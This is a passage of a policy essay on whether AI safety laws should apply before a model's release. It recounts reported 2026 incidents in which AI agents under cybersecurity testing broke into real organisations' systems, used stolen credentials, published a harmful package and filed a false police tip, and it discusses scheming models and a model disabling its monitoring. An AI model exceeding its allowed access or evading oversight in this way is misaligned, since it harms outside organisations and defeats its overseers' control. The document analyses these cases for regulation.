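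Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were probably the intruders until July 20, while it was investigating an alert about its own network.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May an agent in a training run had used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to look for a file, so METR was right that trouble could start during training. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed the tests on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI accepts that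 some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What other developers and testers found

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left a connection open.

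Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further. A third, an internal research model, broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

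The review also missed a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems in January. Anthropic found the case in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to a mistake in running the tests than to a fault in the models. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Better network settings would fix only part of the problem.

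The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a related problem with Mythos 5. It deliberately gave the model internet access, as it did in all such tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access in these tests by default.

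In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its evaluations and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around limits on data access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

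On July 18, one model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it 81 days later, in October, when Anthropic told them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

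### Which of the models were unreleased

Only some of the models were unreleased, and duties triggered by release would affect those models differently from the released ones. News reports often miss this distinction and treat all the cases as one story about rogue AI.

| Model | Status | Outsiders affected | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Not meant for release | Hugging Face, some of its customers, and users of two other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
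| GPT-5.6 Sol | On sale, but tested with fewer safeguards | Hugging Face, in a smaller role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's research model | Internal | One company | Anthropic, in its review |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Early version of a product | One organisation | Anthropic, after its first search missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | A product, tested without its usual safeguards | One company | Anthropic, in its review |
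| Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | A product for selected partners, tested without its usual safeguards | A security company and the owners of other systems that ran the package | Anthropic, in its review |
| Mythos 5, in the UK test | The same product, also without its usual safeguards | Several people and organisations | The UK institute |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On sale | Philadelphia police | Anthropic |

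The two research models are the clearest examples of what duties tied to release fail to cover. OpenAI did not intend to release its model, so those duties would never have applied to it.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the tests in Anthropic's July disclosure as pre-deployment. Duties tied to release would not yet apply to a product at that stage. A law could still require the company to disclose such an incident in the report it publishes at release, but that would be too late to help the organisation whose systems the model had entered.

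Release-based duties could already apply to GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 because both had customers, so the false tip to the police is weak evidence against a release trigger. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case for release triggers because OpenAI was running it without some of the protections that customers' copies have. A law that requires safeguards only on the version a company sells would still let the company run an unprotected copy in-house.

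The British test raises another problem of definition. SB 53 makes an exception for outside evaluators, so a model could harm people while running on a government tester's computers and still count as unreleased.

### How far the incidents answer the argument

The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers. Hugging Face did not have to use OpenAI's research model to be harmed by it.

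They also weaken the argument that an unreleased model has few users. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the tests involved tens of thousands of agents across several models. The 2,000 employees in the earlier example could have only a limited number of conversations a day, but a handful of employees running agents can produce as much activity as a large number of customers.

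An unreleased model can also be more dangerous per use than a released one because it may run without product safeguards. OpenAI reports that the protections on its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, and Anthropic reports that its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did. These accounts are plausible because developers switch safeguards off to measure a model's full abilities, although both companies have an interest in reassuring customers. OpenAI's research model was about the same size as the one it was selling. A test of marginal risk should therefore compare the conditions in which the models run as well as the models themselves.

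The faults appeared in tests, before anyone had put the research models in charge of anything important, and OpenAI stopped all work with its model by July 25. This is roughly the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so it also gives their view some support, but the test itself caused the harm.

The attack was also more predictable than "speculative" implies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published a day after OpenAI's announcement, argued that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already pointed to models being capable of such an attack. It was harder to predict that they would carry one out without being asked. Lawmakers who had accepted test results as evidence, as the California report recommends, could have foreseen at least the capability.

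None of this was close to a catastrophe by SB 53's definition. The known harm is stolen data and credentials, unauthorised access and cleanup work. The agents at Hugging Face had enough access to do worse, but apparently acted only to raise their test scores. That is a reason for concern, but nobody can calculate the chance of a disaster from it. The incidents also provide no evidence about two of the dangers METR identifies, since none involved an outsider stealing a model's weights or an employee deliberately misusing a model.

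The rates vary too much to give a probability. About one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs led to a break-in (six of 141,006), while the British institute saw harmful behaviour in about one in five of its runs (nine of 43). The institute had deliberately connected every run to the internet and counted a wider range of behaviour. Both figures come from tests in which the model's task was to break into something, so they would be a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves while it helps an engineer write code.

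The number of known cases also depends on who is looking for them. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in January and from April onwards, while people debating AI law still had no such cases to discuss. The lack of known cases before July 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

It is harder still to show that a particular duty would have prevented any of this harm. SB 53 was already in force and required OpenAI to have a framework covering the risks of internal use. Most of the serious harm occurred during tests for dangerous abilities, so a duty to test models earlier, as METR recommends, might have made things worse unless it came with containment rules.

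A duty to check that test environments are really offline could well have prevented the incidents that Anthropic reported in July. It would have been less useful at OpenAI, where the agents got through the environment's barriers. OpenAI might have avoided the attack if a rule had required it to stop the tests after the alert on June 27, or to report the alert to someone outside who would have insisted on stopping them. But the staff on call looked into that alert and did not think it serious, and a regulator reading a short notice might have agreed.

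### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Supporters of a release trigger can reply that the law already covers such cases. California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, 2026, relies on two old and general kinds of law, neither of which depends on whether a company has released a model. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

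Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is true, investigators have already used a general consumer law to get information about unreleased models that the public did not have.

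The court has yet to rule on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards.

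The possible penalties are hard to estimate. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person OpenAI misled, the total would be far larger. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders it seeks may matter more than the money, since they could force OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models.

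The suit is good evidence that the law still applies to a company that keeps a model in-house, but weaker evidence that existing law is enough. The state sued four months after the attack. Part of its case also rests on what OpenAI had told the public, so a company that made no promises about safety would be harder to accuse of deception.

Existing law was also little use to the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July. They didn't know about the break-ins until the company told them, so they could not have complained to a court or an attorney general before then.

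## Limiting cost and regulatory overreach

Even if an unreleased model can do real harm, a rule against that harm could cost more than it saves or give officials powers they later misuse. Opponents of AI regulation tend to use "overreach" for five different faults, and a law can have one without the others.

Compliance may cost too much. Vague definitions may leave companies unsure what they have to do. Regulators may extend a law to companies and activities that the legislature did not intend to cover. Large companies may welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow, which is one form of regulatory capture. The state may also interfere with research and speech, or expose trade secrets.

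These claims are relevant to the choice of trigger only if the problems they describe are worse when duties begin before release. A claim that applies equally to duties that begin at release supports less regulation, whichever trigger is used.

### SB 1047, from first draft to veto

Critics made all five claims against California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In the bill's first version, the main duty came before training. A developer would have had to determine that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its planned model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it would have had to follow a long list of safety procedures. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the system and charged developers fees to cover its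 costs.

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who later wrote about entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, responded the same week with *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the bill. He argued that nobody can give such an assurance about a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can predict roughly how a model will score on standard tests, but some abilities appear only during training. Misuse is also hard to rule out. Ball showed GPT-4 writing a phishing email for someone who claimed to be the IT director of a wastewater plant, and asked how Apple could guarantee that nobody would commit a crime with a MacBook it hadn't built yet.

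The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* similarly objected, on behalf of the technology industry, that the bill made companies vouch for a model's safety before they could do the testing that reveals its faults.

These were good objections to the first version, but Ball exaggerated the threat of prison. He wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, but perjury requires a knowingly false statement. By April, in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he was also dismissing models that break the law on their own as "the stuff of science fiction". That looks much less convincing since the attack on Hugging Face, although the known damage there was far below the $500 million that concerned the bill's drafters.

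Legislators addressed many of the objections to SB 1047 in August 2024. *Guide to SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, lists the changes, many of which Anthropic had suggested. Legislators removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, required developers to take only reasonable care, and moved the specific tests from before training to before deployment.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still imposed duties at two points before release. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to cover the risk of someone using the model to create another dangerous model.

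The developer next had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or similar harm before first using it for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, or offering it to the public. It could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable. After going ahead, it had 30 days to send the attorney general a signed statement. Ordinary internal use therefore triggered these duties. The wording was clearer than SB 53's "extensively", though a developer could still have argued about what counts as evaluation.

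The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have needed an independent audit every year. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the industry and for open-source developers, would have had to approve any change to the computing thresholds. If a violation caused injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest models covered, the maximum penalty would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

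Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objects mainly to how the bill selected which models to regulate. He thought size was a poor guide to danger, and that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

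Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. His summary understates the bill, which also had audit and shutdown requirements and banned the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Newsom's veto message is weak evidence against development-stage duties. His interest in high-risk settings points towards rules on use, but he never objected to the timing of the duties, and he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. According to Fortune (2024), he sought advice from a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill and whose AI startup had raised $230 million. The group's report led to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) describes the law as putting "commonsense guardrails on the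 development" of frontier models.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

SB 53 began as a smaller bill than SB 1047, and legislators cut it further to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists these cuts.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
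| Changes to which companies or models the law covers | An agency could change the computing thresholds with the board's approval | The attorney general could change the definition of a developer | Only the legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| Main financial threshold | $100 million in training costs | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
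| Risk assessments for internal use | Signed statement to the attorney general | Public | Confidential summaries |

Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excused false statements companies made reasonably and in good faith. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill in September 2025, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

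The cuts addressed several complaints about overreach. For example, officials can no longer bring a company under the law by regulation. But most of the cuts also removed a way to check whether companies comply, or a reason for them to comply. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion.

In one of the less noticed cuts, legislators limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, so a loss of control now counts only if someone dies or is injured. This mattered in 2026, when California did not treat the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, as reportable. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. California could have argued that the attack met that test, though OpenAI could have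 disputed it.

### What compliance costs

The usual evidence on cost comes from Europe. The R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* cites a Centre for European Policy Studies study estimating that the EU AI Act would normally add 5–15% to a company's spending on AI, and at most 17%. According to the article, the true figure is probably higher, because the study predates ChatGPT and assumed that most AI systems had narrow purposes.

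The R Street article uses those figures to criticise state bills on discrimination, such as Texas's HB 1709. Most of the cost of those bills falls at or after release, so the figures have little to do with development-stage duties.

No good public figures exist for the cost of the duty that matters most here, the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but it is easy to estimate roughly. This estimate assumes a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that would owe the summaries. It also assumes that the developer's safety researchers spend six working weeks in total on each summary, and that other staff help as follows.

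| Staff | Hours per summary | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 240 | 960 |
| Engineers who collect usage records | 80 | 320 |
| Lawyers | 60 | 240 |
| Senior managers | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 |

At $300 an hour, including salaries, benefits and overheads, the summaries cost $480,000 a year, or just under 0.1% of revenue. If they take ten times as many hours as estimated, the cost is still only about 1% of revenue.

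This leaves out the assessments that the company summarises. Ten full-time specialists, each working 1,800 hours a year at the same rate, would add $5.4 million and bring the total to about 1.2% of revenue. A careful developer would test its models anyway, so not all of that cost comes from the law. A company with $20 billion in revenue could do the same work for 0.03% of its revenue, so the relative burden is 40 times heavier on the smaller company. Like the burden on startups, this difference supports a high revenue threshold rather than a later trigger.

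Audits would cost more. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call auditing effective but expensive, and they found no American agency with the staff to do it. An annual audit costs about the same whether the law's other duties start at release or earlier.

Delay is the strongest cost objection to development-stage duties in particular. Suppose the law makes the same developer wait a month before its 500 engineers can use a new model that would make them 10% more productive. At 160 hours each and $300 an hour, the developer loses $2.4 million worth of work, five times the yearly cost of the summaries. It also loses sales if it has to wait before release, but its engineers can keep using the model in the meantime.

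### Vague definitions

When a law is vague, cautious companies spend money doing more than it requires, while bolder ones do less and hope to win in court. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns that how legislators define AI could greatly affect what the law covers. He borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency to describe rules that officials write before they understand the problem.

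SB 1047, at least in its first version, is a fair example. It covered some models merely because they had "similar general capability", and Ball reasonably asked what they had to be similar to. He also worried that it would cover startups as small models caught up with large ones. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* also criticizes the bill's "definitional ambiguity", but it describes the bill as requiring zero possibility of hazardous capabilities, which is stricter than even the first version.

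By 2026 the hardest term to define was recursive self-improvement. Lorica asks whether a ban on it would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Every frontier developer already does something like this, so a broad definition would ban normal work and a narrow one might ban nothing.

He is more favourable to requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one. Such a rule doesn't depend on agreement about what self-improvement is, although someone still has to decide what counts as passing. He doubts a proposal to make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for research. Customers might never discover what the model would do with access to a developer's training systems.

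This objection counts more against development-stage duties, since internal use is harder to define than release. But a legislature can base most of those duties on things a company can record, such as operations used in training or permission to change training code. It can't define a ban on self-improvement that way, and such a ban would be a poor first step.

### Regulators who widen their remit

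In October 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology and used to lead the administration's AI policy, objected that Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But it would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, which he thought would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

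The arithmetic partly supports him. On the A100 chips from the earlier example, 10²⁵ operations take about 8.9 million chip-hours at full speed. If the chips run at 40% of full speed and rent for $2 an hour, the computation costs about $45 million. A well-funded startup can pay this today, and the price will fall.

Adding a revenue or spending threshold would solve the problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's policy framework covers only developers that pass 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft bill includes the same financial condition, it exempts nearly all startups, however cheap computing becomes. Sacks's concern is justified if the bill relies on computing power alone.

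SB 1047 used a fixed dollar amount for the same purpose. The agency could change the number of operations, but only a new law could change the $100 million minimum. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the bill would have covered only larger and larger training runs.

Regulators can also stretch a law's purpose. The R Street article compares AI bills with Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education. By its account, officials took rules that the public had accepted for narrow purposes, such as fairness in women's sports, and used them to police speech. Guha and colleagues likewise ask how lawmakers can keep the scope of AI rules from growing too wide.

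Recent evidence on whether regulation tends to expand is mixed. California's November recommendations, which would include an emergency power to order shutdowns, came less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. Critics had predicted this kind of growth. But the recommendations followed a serious incident, and the legislature still has to vote on them. The EU postponed many of its duties in the same year.

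Some critics want laws to include sunset clauses, so that they expire unless the legislature renews them. A Lawfare discussion of state AI laws criticises them for lacking these clauses and for collecting too little data on whether they work. Sunset clauses are useful only with that data, because legislators will otherwise renew or drop a law on instinct. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 instead puts a time limit on a restriction on states. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that target the development of models, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

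Courts can also limit what officials do. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to sue to fine a company, and a judge would have decided whether the company had taken reasonable care. A law on internal use could require an agency to get a court order before stopping a training run or seizing model weights, but let it collect routine reports without one. Getting an order might take too long in an emergency, so the agency might need the power to act first and get a judge's approval within a few days.

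A regulator's remit can also grow when duties begin at release. Title IX's did, though that law has nothing to do with product development. The risk is somewhat greater when duties begin before release, because a regulator that can look inside a company will see more things it might want to control. Sunset clauses, fixed thresholds and court orders work equally well in both cases.

### Capture by large companies

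In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for federal legislation that included duties that apply before release. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks called it "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's reasoning that big laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. Fortune (2026) describes his broader accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow.

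Guha and colleagues warn that licensing can protect established companies, because a challenger needs money and lawyers before it can compete. A licence to train would hinder challengers more than a licence to sell, since a challenger without one could not build a model to show investors.

Whether a particular law works this way depends on whom it covers. Amodei answered the charge in an August post that The Code reproduces. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage, and pointed out that SB 53 and SB 1047 exempt companies below certain limits. He slightly overstated SB 53's exemption, since the law gives smaller frontier developers a few duties. But the small custom models that Sacks describes fall far below 10²⁶ operations, so a law with a high threshold wouldn't affect their makers.

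High thresholds are again open to Newsom's objection, however. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. A law can't exempt every small developer and also cover every dangerous small model. Exempting small developers seems the better choice for addressing the risks of internal use, because running thousands of agents on AI research takes more computing power than they can afford.

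Anthropic's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. Companies can also influence a law by weakening it. The cuts to SB 53, made in response to opponents that were mostly industry groups, spared the largest companies audits and bigger fines.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval. Europe's new strict liability rules begin on December 9, 2026. Lawsuits avoid the fixed costs of an approval system, but product liability mainly covers people injured by defective products. It offers little against a model that its developer never supplies to anyone. Hugging Face, for example, would probably have to rely on other kinds of law, such as negligence. Sacks's alternative therefore leaves much the same gap as tying duties to market release.

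### Research, speech and trade secrets

The R Street article compares AI rules to punishing a library because a bigot borrowed its books. It argues that if developers are liable for discriminatory output, they will train their models to avoid controversial subjects, and the state will indirectly shape what people can learn. This is a serious objection to rules on models' public output, but it hardly applies to a confidential report about an internal model, which has no public audience.

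A different free-speech argument does apply to disclosure. The US Constitution limits the government's power to compel companies' speech as well as restrict it. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. A developer could challenge a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk on similar grounds. A duty to publish facts, such as test results, should be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions. The free-speech argument is no weaker when the duty to publish applies at release.

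State intrusion into research is the part of this claim most specific to development. Ball complained that SB 1047 required developers to satisfy the state before they could learn what their model was like. The August amendments largely fixed this by moving the tests, and a duty to report on experiments afterwards doesn't create the problem.

Trade secrets are also more vulnerable before release. Once a model is on sale, competitors can study its behaviour and may guess partly how it works. Before then, its training method and even its existence may be secret. An official who learns this information could leak it, take it to a new job at a rival company, or lose it to hackers.

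SB 53 protects trade secrets by letting companies remove them from what they publish, provided they explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The state must also limit access to the confidential summaries on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

A summary can also leave out most of a company's secrets. For example, the government can learn that an unreleased model tried to disable its monitoring in three of 200 tests without learning how the company trained it. A demand for code and weights, like the one in the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is much more dangerous, because anyone who stole the government's copy would have the model.

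## Weighing the possibility of an intelligence explosion inside one company

The main reason to regulate before release, despite the drawbacks, is that AI could greatly speed up AI research inside a single company. The most dangerous period might then come before that company had released anything.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

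People who make the argument today assume less than Good did. An AI model only has to be good at AI research, not better than everyone at everything. That research mostly means writing code, choosing training data, running experiments and interpreting the results. A developer has at most a few thousand people doing this work, but it can run far more copies of a model. If the copies find a way to train a better model on the same chips, the company can switch to that model and the research goes faster. The company needs chips, electricity and money to do this, but it doesn't need customers.

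*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive describing a spectrum of ways AI can help build AI. At one end, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future.

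### Why a duty at release could come too late

Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could end badly. In one, a company unknowingly hands its research to a model that schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model would then help build its own successors, and might replace the safety researchers who are supposed to check them, while gaining access to more of the company's resources.

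The other danger exists even if the model is obedient. A company's leaders could gain abilities that nobody else has, or knows about, and use them to build up economic and political power. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly. They also expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, because the company with the best AI researchers can use them to get further ahead.

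Duties triggered by release could fail to prevent a company from losing control of its models or using them to seize power if four conditions held. The company would have to be able to automate most of its research, and its models would have to improve a great deal between releases. The improved models, or the people who control them, would have to be able to do serious harm from inside the company, and that harm would have to be hard to undo. A safety report due on release day would then come too late to prevent the harm, and the company might never reach another release.

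A release trigger would still apply often to a developer that releases often. A developer that releases a new model every two months has to comply with its release duties every two months, and outsiders can see roughly how good its models are. The argument therefore depends on how fast AI progress inside the company could be, because that determines how much can happen between releases.

### A simple model of the speed

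Economists who study this question often use a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed set of chips. Cumulative research effort is all the research anyone has put into the problem so far.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research a month. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

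If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the doublings keep getting faster, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. If r is below 1, they slow down.

Suppose a company's first doubling takes three months. If r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so the next three take about 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5 months. If r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, so the next two take about 4.0 and 5.4 months.

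| Time since AI took over the research | Doublings if r = 0.7 | Doublings if r = 1 | Doublings if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six months | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Twelve months | 2.9 | 4 | 7.5 |

In the first six months, r makes little difference. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 3.4 in the slow case and 4.9 in the fast one, and an outsider might not be able to tell the two cases apart. After twelve months the factors are about 7.6 and 190. The case against a release trigger therefore depends on both r and how long a company keeps its best models in-house. Claude Mythos Preview was first used internally six weeks before its limited preview, which would allow about half a doubling in efficiency whatever r is. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months, which would allow about two doublings.

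In the fast case, a regulator who judged by past progress would also underestimate later progress, because the company makes 2.3 doublings in the first half of the year and more than five in the second.

The model can't be right for long when r is above 1. With r = 1.5, the doubling times add up to about 14.5 months, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings within that time. Something, such as the physical limits of the chips, would have to stop this. The formula is a rough guide to the early months, but it can't reliably predict where the growth would end.

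The assumption that the first doubling takes three months matters as much as r does. If it took a year, the company would have made exactly one doubling after twelve months, whatever the value of r. For comparison, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or doubled in efficiency every 13 months.

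By that measure, progress would be fast even in the slow case. Automated researchers would make about three years of progress in their first year if r = 0.7, and about eight if r = 1.5. Patel and Han used small models and public methods, so leading companies may normally progress faster than this, which would make the comparison less dramatic. Still, three years of progress in one year could catch a regulator badly unprepared, even though it isn't an explosion in the strict sense.

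### What r might be

Nobody has measured r for fully automated research, because no company has fully automated it. The available estimates are based on how quickly human researchers have improved software.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adjusted the computer vision figure for factors such as limited computing power. His median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 1 is about 58%.

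Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used this range to simulate what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, mentions economic models in which many years of progress take only months.

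These estimates may all overstate r for a company whose computing power stays fixed. Past researchers were getting many more chips to test their ideas on while they improved their software, so some of the progress attributed to the researchers may have come from the extra chips. The figures for chess and computer vision may also be a poor guide to language models. It's fair to treat r above 1 as about as likely as not, and hard to justify much more confidence either way.

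### Chips, slow experiments and diminishing returns

Sceptics mostly object that the slow part of AI research is running experiments, not thinking. Suppose researchers spend six weeks of a ten-week project waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.6. Even if everything else took no time, the factor would rise to 1.7.

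AI researchers could partly get around this by choosing their experiments better, stopping hopeless ones early and testing ideas on smaller models. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. How much this helps is the main point of disagreement, and the data so far can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four leading AI companies had combined researchers and computing power. They estimated that companies could replace computing power with research labour fairly easily under one method, but hardly at all under another that allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments.

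Patel and Han think new model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of computing usable, for example by keeping huge training runs stable. A company with a fixed number of chips would gain less from that research. Better data looks more promising for automated researchers, because they can train models on different datasets and see which data works best. But each test needs chips, and companies may also run out of good data.

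Large training runs are also slow. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months. In the fast case above, the fourth doubling takes six weeks, so it could not depend on a new run of that size. It would have to come from post-training or from better ways of using an existing model. Developers do make large gains that way, so slow training runs limit the speed of growth but don't rule out rapid growth.

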